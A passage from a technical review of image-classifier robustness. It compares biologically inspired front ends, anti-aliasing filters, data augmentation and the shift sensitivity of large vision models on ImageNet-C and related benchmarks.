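| No light adaptation | 69.8% | 35.2% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 55.1% | 0.826 |
| No contrast normalization | 70.7% | 39.2% | 30.4% | 41.7% | 53.5% | 0.768 |
| No subcortical noise | 72.6% | 39.9% | 32.2% | 41.9% | 48.5% | – |
| No VOneBlock | 71.6% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 42.7% | 51.8% | – |

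The network with only the model of the retina and LGN does best on corrupted images. It scores 3.9 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, and adding the model of V1 lowers the score by 0.8 points. That difference is small, but the two networks of each kind varied by only about 0.2 points.

A closer match to V1 also does not always make a network more robust. Removing the EVNet's M cells or contrast normalization eliminates nearly all of its advantage over the VOneNet in matching V1, but barely lowers its accuracy on corrupted images. Removing the P cells improves the match but lowers corruption accuracy by 7 points, presumably because the network loses colour information. If the closer match were the source of the robustness gain, removing the M cells or normalization should have lowered corruption accuracy substantially, and removing the P cells should have raised it.

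Piper and colleagues read the evidence more favourably. They judge the variants mainly by the average over attacks, corruptions and changes of style, and removing the VOneBlock lowers that average by 0.3 points. They consider the two stages complementary, with the subcortical model making the network less sensitive to brightness and contrast and the VOneBlock making it less sensitive to position and polarity. This explanation fits the results on attacks, where the VOneBlock adds 2 points, but it does not explain why the block lowers accuracy on corrupted images.

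The V1 noise might explain this. Removing the VOneBlock removes both its filters and its noise, and in the original VOneNet, removing the noise alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 1.5 points. In the noise-free 2024 experiments with ResNet-18, combining the retina and V1 models did help more than using either alone. Relative to the ordinary network, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 12.7% with the retina model, 10.3% with the V1 model and 18.1% with both. Piper and colleagues did not test a noise-free EVNet on ImageNet. When they removed the subcortical noise, they increased the V1 noise to keep the total variance at its target.

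The ImageNet results support modelling specific operations of early vision, above all smoothing in separate colour channels and correcting for overall brightness, but they do not support the claim that more complete models are generally more robust.

### Push-pull inhibition

Some simple cells in V1 receive inhibition from cells that prefer the same pattern with light and dark exchanged. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, built this mechanism into the first layer of a ResNet. Unlike the EVNet's filters, theirs are trained. Training sets a push kernel w, as in any convolution, and a formula derives the pull kernel from it:

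w_pull = −w + w_max + w_min,

where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights of w. The output of the layer is

ReLU(x ∗ w) − α · ReLU(x ∗ w_pull ∗ m) + b,

where m averages over 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 positions and α is the strength of the inhibition, which is also trained.

The layer suppresses isolated responses and keeps those that neighbouring positions share. This is easiest to see when w_max and w_min cancel, which makes the pull kernel exactly −w. If the push kernel gives 3 at a position and at its neighbours, as it might along an edge, the average is 3, the pull response is ReLU(−3) = 0, and the output stays at 3. If noise produces a 2 between a −3 and a −4, the average is −1.67 and the pull response is 1.67, so with α = 1 the output drops from 2 to 0.33.

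On ImageNet-C, push-pull inhibition lowered ResNet-50's mean raw error from 66.7% to 64.5%. The paper calls this figure mCE but does not divide by AlexNet's errors. The benefit was concentrated in a few corruptions. With 3 × 3 averaging, errors fell by 19% on pixelation and 9% on elastic distortion but only 1 to 2% on noise, and they rose by 2% on fog. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the same design cut errors on Gaussian and shot noise by 12 to 14% but raised them by 6% on fog and 9% on low contrast.

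Bennabhaktula and colleagues also trained two blur-pooling designs with the same settings, a rare direct comparison. On average across the ImageNet-C corruptions, push-pull inhibition reduced errors by 3.3%, Zhang's filters by 3.8%, and the design of Vasconcelos and colleagues by 6.2%. Adding push-pull inhibition to the Vasconcelos design lowered its raw error only from 62.6% to 62.1%. Longer training could change these gaps, since all the networks trained for just 20 passes through the data and the ordinary network's error rate was about 6 points higher than that of Zhang's ResNet-50.

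Training left most values of α near zero, so there was little inhibition in the trained networks. Bennabhaktula and colleagues got a stronger effect by fixing α at values from 0.5 to 6. In a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, this cut errors on corrupted images by about 7% but raised the error on clean images from 20.7% to about 25%. The result was almost the same without the averaging step. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation above, because if the two kernels are exact opposites, an unaveraged pull response is zero wherever the push response is positive.

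Vision transformers have no first convolution of this kind, so van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, moved the inhibition into the attention layers. In ordinary attention, a softmax function turns the raw scores A between patches into positive weights A⁺. Their version applies the softmax to −A as well, which gives weights A⁻ that are largest for the least relevant patches, and subtracts one from the other:

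Ã = max(A⁺ − αA⁻, ε).

Here ε is a tiny positive number, α is trained, and a final step rescales the weights to sum to one. For three patches with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, ordinary attention gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. With α = 1, inhibited attention gives 0.72, 0.28 and practically 0.

The change barely affected the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer (79.0% against 78.9%). Accuracy on the artworks of ImageNet-R rose from 39.4% to 40.4%. On ImageNet-C, van der Wal and colleagues report the best relative corruption error among the transformers they compared. The mechanism is only loosely linked to biology, since it acts in every layer and uses no measurements of neurons.

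### Divisive normalization

The contrast normalization in the EVNet is a form of divisive normalization, which the original VOneBlock lacks. Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added a divisive normalization layer to the V1 stage of a VOneNet. The resulting network was 18% more accurate on corrupted images, in relative terms, than the ordinary network without a V1 stage, and it kept 99% of that network's accuracy on clean images. The 18% includes any gain from the V1 filters themselves, so the effect of the normalization layer alone must be smaller.

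*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* isolates that effect better and reports an overall gain of only half a point. Normalization helped most with pixelation, elastic distortion, defocus blur and brightness, by 1.0 to 1.3 points each.

The results on fog are more encouraging in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation* (2022) reports that multiple normalization layers improved a U-Net, a common segmentation network, on the Cityscapes street scenes. In a master's thesis, Hernandez (2022) compared segmentation networks with and without normalization on Cityscapes and on a foggy version of it, and the advantage of normalization grew steadily as the weather got worse. Hernandez attributes this to features that vary less with local contrast and lighting. One would expect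 normalization to help in fog in this way, but the EVNet did not show this benefit.

### Centre-surround filters and sparse contrast

Researchers have also used centre-surround filters without the EVNet's other components. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network by Babaiee and colleagues that feeds the output of such filters into deeper layers. This network was more robust than its baseline on NORB, a small dataset of photographed toys. Hasani and colleagues instead applied difference-of-Gaussians filters to a network's first feature maps.

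Stracke and colleagues themselves leave the network unchanged and preprocess its input with fixed steps. The first step optionally converts the colours, either to plain brightness or to black-white, red-green and blue-yellow channels. The second blurs each channel y five times in succession with a 3 × 3 average and subtracts the mean of the blurred versions y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽⁵⁾ from the original:

z = y − (y⁽¹⁾ + … + y⁽⁵⁾)/5.

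With a single blur, a row of pixels with the values 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6 becomes 0, 0, −1.33, 1.33, 0, 0. Only the two pixels at the edge have nonzero values, and adding 10 to every original pixel would give the same result. The optional third step sets the weakest values to zero.

Stracke and colleagues trained five segmentation networks on Cityscapes, which contains daytime scenes, and tested them on two datasets of street scenes at night and in bad weather. Compared with the same networks trained on ordinary colour images, those with the preprocessing were about as accurate by day and more accurate at night. Accuracy did not fall when up to 70% of the input values were set to zero at test time, even though the networks had trained on complete inputs. These results concern only lighting in street scenes. For image classification, they tested the method only on CIFAR-100, another dataset of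 small images.

### The gap-junction filter

Light-sensitive cells in the retina exchange current through direct connections called gap junctions. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulate a grid of such cells, one per pixel. The voltage Vᵢ of each cell follows

c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + Σ g_gap(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ,

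where Iᵢ is the current that the pixel's light produces, c is the cell's capacitance, and the first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage back to its resting value E_L. The sum runs over the neighbouring cells and pulls each voltage towards theirs, so the grid blurs the image. The filter runs for 300 simulated milliseconds and passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary network. Its parameters are fixed.

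Yue and colleagues tested the filter only against attacks, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Under PGD, the multi-step attack, ResNet-50 scored 47.5% with the filter, compared with about 10% for defences that compress the image or use fewer brightness levels. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised the score to 83.1%.

The attacker in these tests did not compute gradients through the filter, and the scores show a typical sign of gradient masking. The noise-trained ResNet-50 did worse against a single-step attack (75.7%) than against PGD, which normally does more damage. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a 600-step recurrent network so that gradients could pass through it, the attacks succeeded and the gain in robustness disappeared. They defend the original test by arguing that the brain sends no feedback from the cortex to the retina, but an attacker with a copy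 of the software can compute the gradients without such a pathway.

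## Do the gains survive data augmentation and a change of backbone?

Most experiments on blur-pooling and biological front ends used ordinary training, which only crops and mirrors the photographs at random. Most also used a single backbone (the architecture that receives the filters or the front end), usually a ResNet. In practice, engineers often alter the training images much more heavily (data augmentation) and choose among many backbones.

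Augmentation could make the fixed components redundant, because a network trained on many distorted images may learn the tolerance that a blur filter or a V1 model would otherwise supply. In that case, the gap in robustness between networks with and without the component should shrink towards zero. Alternatively, the gains from augmentation and from the component could add up, for example because some layers cannot learn to smooth their input whatever images the network is trained on. The gap should then stay about the same size.

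### Three augmentation methods

RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, such as rotation, to each training picture, all at one strength that the engineer sets.

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) sends each picture through three short chains of random operations, averages the results with random weights, and blends that average with the original. It also adds a training penalty when the network's predictions for the original and two such blends differ.

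*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) uses random image filters, smooth warps and random colour curves, and mixes the results in much the same way.

Data augmentation improves accuracy on corrupted images far more than the architectural remedies do. In the comparison by Modas and colleagues, AugMix raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from 38.1% to 48.3%, and PRIME raised it to 55.0%. Zhang's strongest blur filter gained about 2.5 points on corrupted images, and the EVNet front end gained about 3. AugMix and PRIME also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 77.5% and 77.0% respectively. Augmentation doesn't slow the finished network, but in tests on 100 ImageNet classes, AugMix lengthened training by 20% and PRIME by 27%.

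The comparison is fair only if the training images do not contain the test corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues left operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness out of AugMix, and Modas and colleagues left added noise out of PRIME. But PRIME's random filters can still blur or sharpen an image, and its colour curves can change contrast, so its training images are probably closer to some of the test corruptions than AugMix's are.

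### RandAugment with anti-aliasing filters

Vasconcelos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with RandAugment, leaving out the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. Adding their anti-aliasing filters lowered mCE from 67.4 to 65.5. A network with neither filters nor RandAugment had an mCE of 71.2. The 1.9-point gain from the filters is close to the roughly two points they seem to provide without augmentation. Replacing ReLU with Swish, a smoother activation function that creates fewer high frequencies, left the gain about the same. With RandAugment and Swish, the filters lowered mCE from 66.9 to 64.9.

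On average, then, the gains add up. But the filters help with different corruptions once the network trains with RandAugment. These are some of the corruption errors relative to AlexNet:

| Corruption | Neither | RandAugment | RandAugment and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70 | 60 | 59 |
| Shot noise | 72 | 58 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 72 | 60 | 61 |
| Glass blur | 87 | 90 | 84 |
| Zoom blur | 76 | 80 | 76 |
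| Pixelation | 81 | 86 | 82 |
| Fog | 51 | 44 | 41 |
| Contrast | 66 | 57 | 55 |
| All 15 (mCE) | 71.2 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

With RandAugment, the filters make no difference to noise errors on average. Without augmentation, they lowered each of the three noise errors by about two points. RandAugment alone lowers them by 10 to 14 points, although it adds no noise to the training images.

On glass blur, zoom blur and pixelation, by contrast, RandAugment makes the network worse, and the filters undo most or all of the damage. Each score comes from one network, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The results for glass and zoom blur look solid, though, because all four filter arrangements tested lowered the error, from 90 to between 84 and 86 on glass blur and from 80 to 75 or 76 on zoom blur. On pixelation, the error fell only when the max-pooling layer or the strided block convolutions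 had filters as well as the shortcuts.

The filters improved clean accuracy more with augmentation than without it. With RandAugment, they raised accuracy from 77.38% to 78.85%, averaged over three training runs. The paper also gives 77.32% and 78.45% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the gain is between 1.1 and 1.5 points. For networks trained equally long without augmentation, the gain was 0.4 points. RandAugment alone barely changed clean accuracy. Neither hypothesis predicts that a filter should help more with augmentation, and the paper does not isolate the reason.

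### Which frequencies each method helps

To see how filters and RandAugment differ, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran their 16-band frequency test on ResNet-50s trained with and without each. A network that relies heavily on a band loses a lot of accuracy when that band is missing. All the networks lost the most accuracy when the low frequencies were missing.

The network trained with RandAugment alone was more accurate than the ordinary one when the lowest frequencies were missing. When any other band was missing, it was the least accurate of the four networks, and it fell furthest behind the ordinary one when that band was in the middle of the range. The network with both filters and RandAugment beat the ordinary one whichever band was missing, and by a larger margin than the network with filters alone. Dividing the frequencies into 8 or 32 bands gave similar results.

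The paper links the weakness in the middle bands to earlier evidence that augmented networks rely on texture, which mostly occupies those frequencies. It concludes that augmentation alone cannot replace the filters, because augmentation helps only at low frequencies while the filters help in all bands.

The dip in the middle bands is the most informative part of this result, because the RandAugment network was about as accurate as the ordinary one on intact pictures. The dip must therefore come from the two networks using different frequencies. The combined network's advantage is harder to interpret, because it was already more than a point better on intact pictures. The test measures accuracy, so it cannot show directly that the augmented network still suffers from aliasing.

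### Stability when the training pictures are shifted

The most direct way to teach a network to tolerate shifts is to shift its training images. Zhang did this with a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and compared it with networks trained on unshifted images. The table gives accuracies on randomly shifted test images.

| Filter | Consistency, unshifted training | Consistency, shifted training | Accuracy, unshifted training | Accuracy, shifted training |
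|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 96.6% | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| [1, 1] | 90.5% | 97.6% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| [1, 2, 1] | 93.9% | 98.0% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| Five weights | 96.3% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Seven weights | 98.1% | 98.8% | 93.0% | 93.2% |

The redundancy hypothesis holds for accuracy. The seven-weight filter raises accuracy on shifted test images by 5.6 points when the network is trained without shifted images, but lowers it by 0.6 points when the network is trained with them.

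The filters still improve consistency after training on shifted pictures. The weakest filter raises it from 96.6% to 97.6%, and the strongest, with seven weights, raises it to 98.8%. These gains look small because consistency is already close to 100%. The weakest filter removes 20% of disagreements (cases in which two shifted copies get different labels) after unshifted training and 29% after shifted training. The seven-weight filter removes 84% and 65%. Using the seven-weight filter without shifted training also gives better consistency (98.1%) than shifted training without a filter (96.6%).

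Accuracy does not always fall. In a DenseNet trained on shifted images, replacing the average pooling used for subsampling with a seven-weight filter raised consistency from 97.7% to 98.9% and accuracy from 94.4% to 94.6%.

The *AugMix* paper compares augmentation with Zhang's max-blur pooling on ImageNet. In the table, "random operations" means AugMix's operations without the mixing or the penalty for inconsistent predictions. The last column is the flip rate on the translation sequences alone.

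| ResNet-50 | mCE | mFR | Flip rate, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 57.2 | 43 |
| Random operations | 76.1 | 52.2 | 42 |
| Max-blur pooling | 73.4 | 51.2 | 34 |
| AugMix | 68.4 | 37.4 | 25 |

AugMix beats blur-pooling on all three measures, including translation, the perturbation that blur-pooling should handle best. The operations alone do not explain this, since they barely changed the flip rate on translation. The most likely cause is the penalty, which penalizes the network for giving different answers to altered copies of the same image.

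The table overstates the benefit of blur-pooling on corrupted images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the other networks but used Zhang's pretrained blur-pooled network. Zhang's own unfiltered network had an mCE of 76.4, and against that baseline the filter lowers mCE by 3 points instead of 7. The paper shows that augmentation can improve stability more than a filter does. It doesn't combine blur-pooling with AugMix, so it doesn't show whether a filter would still help a network trained with augmentation.

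### PRIME with biological front ends

In 2025, Piper and colleagues used PRIME to train a ResNet-50, a VOneNet and an EVNet, three times each. In this table, the attack scores are averages over twelve white-box attacks, and "style" is accuracy on drawings, cartoons and similar versions of ImageNet objects.

| Network | Clean | Corruptions | Attacks | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 39.1% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
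| VOneNet | 72.9% | 40.4% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 41.9% | 28.3% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 76.0% | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.8% |
| VOneNet with PRIME | 74.0% | 53.4% | 28.7% | 44.3% |
| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0% | 53.2% | 30.7% | 44.2% |

PRIME makes the front ends nearly redundant on corrupted images. The EVNet's lead over the ResNet-50 shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.6, and the VOneNet's from 1.3 to 0.8. These remaining leads are larger than the variation between training runs, but small compared with the 13.5 points that PRIME adds to the plain ResNet-50. The model of the retina and LGN no longer helps with corruptions, since the VOneNet is slightly ahead of the EVNet. The leads on changes of style also shrink, from 3.8 and 4.8 points to about 1.5.

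The loss of accuracy on clean images shrinks much less. With PRIME, the VOneNet is still 2 points less accurate than the ResNet-50, and the EVNet is 4 points less accurate. This is a poor trade-off for someone concerned only with noise, blur and weather.

The lasting advantage is resistance to attack. PRIME raises the ResNet-50 from 8.3% to 14.3%, but the VOneNet reaches 28.7% and the EVNet 30.7%. This is expected, because PRIME's random distortions do not imitate attacks or supply the internal noise that gives the V1 front end most of its protection.

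Piper and colleagues describe the benefits of PRIME and the EVNet as complementary. They report that combining the two beats PRIME alone by 6.2 points, averaged over the three kinds of test. The attack tests account for nearly nine tenths of that gain, and the corruption tests for about 0.2 points.

The EVNet with PRIME nearly matches adversarial training on attacks and is about 10 points more accurate on clean images. Adversarial training scored 31.3% on the same attacks but only 62.4% on clean images and 32.5% on corrupted ones. However, the average attack score includes many weak attacks, and without PRIME the EVNet had little resistance to the stronger ones.

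Bennabhaktula and colleagues combined their push-pull layer with PRIME, AugMix and two other augmentation methods and report further gains in robustness. They call their best result, an "mCE" of 49.95% with PRIME, a new benchmark for ResNet-50. This figure is a plain mean error, so it can't be compared directly with the 57.5 that Modas and colleagues report for PRIME alone, which is relative to AlexNet. The network trained with PRIME alone has a lower plain mean error, 45.0%, so the push-pull result is not a new benchmark. Different training could account for the gap between the two networks.

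### Filters on other backbones

The benefit of anti-aliasing filters depends on how the backbone subsamples. EfficientNet-B0 gained only 0.25 points of clean accuracy from them, against about 1 point for ResNet-50. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the small gain mainly to its lack of strided 1 × 1 shortcuts, and add that the automated search that produced the architecture may have favoured a layout that partly avoids aliasing. With RandAugment the gain was 0.19 points, from 76.98% to 77.17%, hardly more than the variation between runs. These figures are for clean images only, so the filters could still help EfficientNet-B0 more on corrupted ones.

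Lee, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network*, found that the gain from anti-aliasing was similarly smaller in an improved ResNet-50. Adding filters after the strided convolutions raised the accuracy of a plain ResNet-50 from 76.30% to 76.67%. In a version with three other architectural improvements and larger input images, the filters raised accuracy only from 79.27% to 79.39% and reduced throughput from 359 to 312 images per second.

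One of those three improvements, taken from *Bag of Tricks*, was average pooling before the strided shortcuts, so the improved network already had a filter where Vasconcelos and colleagues found one most useful. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that better networks need anti-aliasing less. Lee and colleagues eventually reached an mCE of 48.9, against 76.0 for their plain ResNet-50, but with a network that also used augmentation, distillation and several other changes.

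### Front ends on other backbones

Piper and colleagues also attached the EVNet front end to EfficientNet-B0 and to CORnet-Z, a compact network modelled on the brain's visual areas. They trained both networks without PRIME.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.1% | 18.7% | 26.6% | 29.1% | 40.8% | 30.3% |
| with EVNet front end | 61.4% | 30.7% | 30.5% | 24.3% | 45.0% | 34.1% |
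| CORnet-Z | 53.2% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 12.4% | 29.1% | 18.0% |
| with EVNet front end | 44.7% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 21.3% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises by 3.8 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 3.3 points for CORnet-Z, gains as large as on ResNet-50 or slightly larger. As on ResNet-50, accuracy improves greatly on noise and falls on weather. Noise accounts for 2.7 of CORnet-Z's 3.3 points. Resistance to attack also improves, as it did on ResNet-50. On a set of six weaker attacks, accuracy rises from 20.9% to 45.6% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 17.6% to 31.1% for CORnet-Z.

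Accuracy on clean images falls more than it does on ResNet-50, by 6.7 and 8.5 points instead of 5. The paper suggests that the search behind EfficientNet-B0 tuned it closely to ordinary ImageNet pictures, and that CORnet-Z has too few redundant features to adapt to unusual input, but it does not test either explanation. Training may also matter, because the paper's unmodified EfficientNet-B0 reached only 68.1% on clean images, 8 points below the one that Vasconcelos and colleagues trained.

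Piper and colleagues also tested their noise-free 2024 front ends with VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet. The retina model improved accuracy on corrupted images by 13.7% relative, and the retina and V1 models together improved it by 20.7% relative. Both gains were slightly larger than with ResNet-18. The V1 model alone helped much less than it did with ResNet-18, so its benefit seems to depend more on the backbone than the retina model's does.

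### Larger networks

EfficientNet-B0 is the smallest member of its family, and CORnet-Z is small too, so neither tests whether the gains last as networks grow. For filters, Zhang's ResNets provide a modest test. These are the effects of the five-weight filter on ImageNet:

| Network | Gain in clean accuracy | Consistency without filter | Consistency with filter | Disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
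| ResNet-18 | 1.64 points | 85.11% | 88.25% | 21% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.90 points | 87.56% | 89.49% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 points | 89.20% | 91.31% | 20% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.55 points | 89.81% | 91.74% | 19% |

The filter's gain in clean accuracy falls by two thirds between 18 and 101 layers, but the filter still removes about a fifth of the disagreements between predictions for shifted copies of an image. It therefore still seems useful for stability in deeper networks, at least up to 101 layers. However, all four networks were trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, so the results may not extend to large pretrained models, which differ in the amount of training data as well as in size.

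## Shift sensitivity in vision transformers and models trained on very large datasets

Some newer image models are trained on more than a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains. Many are vision transformers, which have few of the layers that blur-pooling modifies. Researchers disagree about whether such models need architectural changes to handle shifts.

### The case for learning invariance from data

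In a very large and varied collection of photographs, objects appear at many positions, sizes and angles. A network that fits the collection may have to learn that position doesn't matter, even if this isn't built into its layers. In a 2022 passage quoted by Shifman and Weiss, Suriya Gunasekar wrote that with extremely large datasets robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors". A prior here is an assumption built into the architecture, such as shift equivariance.

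*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, makes a similar but broader argument. It argues that large-scale training not tied to one task or dataset "promotes the development of more robust systems", provided that researchers also test on many datasets with little or no further training.

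If this view is right, a network trained on billions of images should rarely change its label when a picture moves by one pixel.

### One-pixel shifts in large models

Shifman and Weiss tested this prediction in 2024 with crop shifts, which imitate a small turn of the camera. They randomly selected 1,000 ImageNet validation images from those whose object stays in view in every possible crop. They tested two models trained on very large datasets: OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. For the architectural approach, they tested an alias-free convnet built from ConvNeXt-T.

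| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Worst-case robustness, 1 pixel | Worst-case robustness, 9 pixels | Consistency, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% | 94.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | 78.3% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 97.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion, with captions | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 94.4% |
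| DINOv2 | very large unlabelled set | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| Alias-free convnet | ImageNet | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 99.1% |

For about one image in fifteen, at least one single-pixel shift changes DINOv2's predicted label. ConvNeXt-L, which was trained only on ImageNet, is at least as stable. The 0.9-point difference between them could be due to chance, given the sample of 1,000 images.

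OpenCLIP was trained on about 1,500 times as many images as ResNet-50 but is slightly less stable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenCLIP because its labels came from the most similar labelled images instead of a trained final layer, and its accuracy was lower, which tends to make labels less stable. The models also differ in architecture and size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. It does show that a model can be this stable without billions of training images, and that a model trained on billions can still be sensitive to shifts.

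The architectural change has a clearer effect. For ConvNeXt-T, some one-pixel shift changes the label of 10.2% of images, compared with 2.7% for the alias-free version, which is 3.4 points less accurate. The mathematical guarantee for the alias-free network covers only circular shifts, but much of the benefit remains under realistic shifts. Its lead over the best large models shrinks as the camera moves further and more new scenery enters the image. Under random shifts of up to nine pixels, the alias-free network is consistent in 96.6% of cases and ConvNeXt-L in 96.3%.

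### Why the retrieval measure looks worse

Many applications use a large model's features instead of its labels. The features are a vector of several hundred to about two thousand numbers that the model computes for each image. For a given image, Shifman and Weiss searched about 1,300 other pictures of the same class for the one with the most similar vector. They then checked whether any one-pixel shift of the image changed which picture was the closest match.

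Worst-case robustness by this measure was 46.3% for ResNet-50, 57.0% for OpenCLIP, 62.4% for DINOv2, 65.6% for ConvNeXt-L and 89.8% for the alias-free convnet. These figures are the basis for the paper's warning that one-pixel shifts affect about 40% of images in the best large models. DINOv2 fails on only 6.5% of images by the label measure.

The gap exists because the retrieval test is much more sensitive. A label changes only if the vector crosses the boundary between two classes, and most vectors lie well away from any boundary. In the retrieval test, all the candidates belong to one class and many are almost equally similar to the query. If the two best matches lie at distances of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny movement of the vector can swap them.

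A swap between two nearly identical pictures of golf balls would hardly matter in most applications, and the score doesn't reflect how far the vector moved. The score is therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often something goes wrong. The alias-free network again ranks best, by a wide margin.

### Choosing the crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss also propose robust inference by crop selection, a remedy that works on any trained network. The method scores every possible crop of the picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. That crop must also score higher than its eight neighbouring crops. The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop, so when the camera moves slightly, the same crop usually scores highest again and the network receives exactly the same input.

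The score does not have to indicate where the object is. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the products, divides the sum and keeps the remainder. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to blobs that differ from their surroundings.

Suppose that the picture is n pixels wide, the crop is k wide and the camera can move by up to Δ pixels. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, worst-case robustness is at least

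((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

With n = 224 and k = 140, there are 85 crop positions along each axis. Together, the one-pixel shifts cover 87 positions per axis, and 83 of these appear in every shifted copy. The winning crop therefore lies in the shared area with probability (83/87)², or 91.0%. Actual robustness can be higher, because the network often gives the same label even when a different crop wins.

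With the Mexican hat filter, DINOv2's worst-case label robustness under one-pixel shifts rose from 93.5% to 98.8% and its retrieval robustness from 62.4% to 95.1%, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. ConvNeXt-T's robustness rose from 89.8% to 97.9%, but its accuracy fell further, from 78.3% to 72.9%. The method discards 61% of the image's area at this crop size, which evidently reduces DINOv2's accuracy less. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy when the original image is large enough for crops of the usual size.

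The guarantee weakens quickly as shifts get larger. For nine-pixel shifts, the bound is only 42%, although DINOv2 with crop selection scored 89.5% in practice. The method also handles only whole-pixel shifts. For circular shifts, letting the crops wrap around the edges gives 100% consistency, and DINOv2's accuracy is then 83.9%.

### Measuring equivariance with a derivative

A more favourable picture of scale comes from Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. Instead of counting label changes after a shift of a chosen size, they measure how fast a network's output changes as a shift begins. For a layer or network f, the Lie derivative is

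Lf(x) = d/dt [Shift₋ₜ(f(Shiftₜ(x)))], evaluated at t = 0.

Local equivariance error measures how far a function f is from being equivariant to shifts. To compute it, shift the input by a tiny distance t, apply f, shift the output back, and take the derivative of the result with respect to t. If f is equivariant, the two shifts cancel and the derivative is zero. For a whole classifier, the output doesn't need shifting back because class scores have no position. The error is the average squared length of the derivative divided by the number of outputs. It includes shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which tests with whole-pixel shifts miss.

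The derivative also reveals which layers cause the error. If layer h comes first and f follows, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

where df is the matrix of derivatives of f. The total is the error that f adds plus the error of h, which f may amplify or shrink.

Gruver and colleagues prove that aliasing causes an error of an exact size. In one dimension, let Hₙ be the amplitude of the wave with n cycles across the image, and let Alias(n) be the frequency at which that wave appears on the sampling grid. Then

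error = (2π)² Σ Hₙ² (Alias(n) − n)².

A grid of 16 samples can represent up to 8 cycles. A wave with 7 cycles keeps its frequency and adds nothing to the sum. A wave with 10 cycles appears at a frequency of −6, so it looks like a 6-cycle wave and moves left when the picture moves right. It adds H² · 16² to the sum. Every wave between 8 and 24 cycles changes frequency by 16, so the error from these waves is proportional to their total energy. A filter that removes high frequencies before subsampling therefore reduces the error.

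### Scale, training and architecture compared

Gruver and colleagues measured translation error in 410 trained classifiers of many kinds and found that it was lower in more accurate models. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers, even though they are designed to be equivariant.

In a set of case studies, blur-pooling noticeably lowered the error of a ResNet-50, but other changes lowered error more, such as using larger transformers or EfficientNets, or training the same network on more data. For ResNeXt-50, which has almost the same architecture as ResNet-50, a modern training recipe reduced the error by about as much as blur-pooling did. That recipe blends pairs of training images or pastes part of one into another, neither of which is obviously related to shifts.

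These results support the claim that networks can learn a good deal of equivariance. They don't show that a filter becomes redundant, because the only network in the case studies with blur-pooling was a ResNet-50. To show that, one would need to add the filter to one of the larger or better-trained networks and find no further improvement.

The learned equivariance also weakens on unfamiliar images. The networks had larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and the errors were larger still on microscope images of tissue and on retinal scans. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar gaps. Azulay and Weiss similarly found in 2018 that predicted labels changed most often for photographs unlike those in the training set.

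The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that larger and more accurate networks tend to be more stable; ConvNeXt-L, for example, is more stable than ConvNeXt-T. But Gruver and colleagues average the error over images, while Shifman and Weiss look for the worst shift for each image. The average error can be low even if a one-pixel shift can change the predicted label for a minority of images.

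### The patch grid as coarse subsampling

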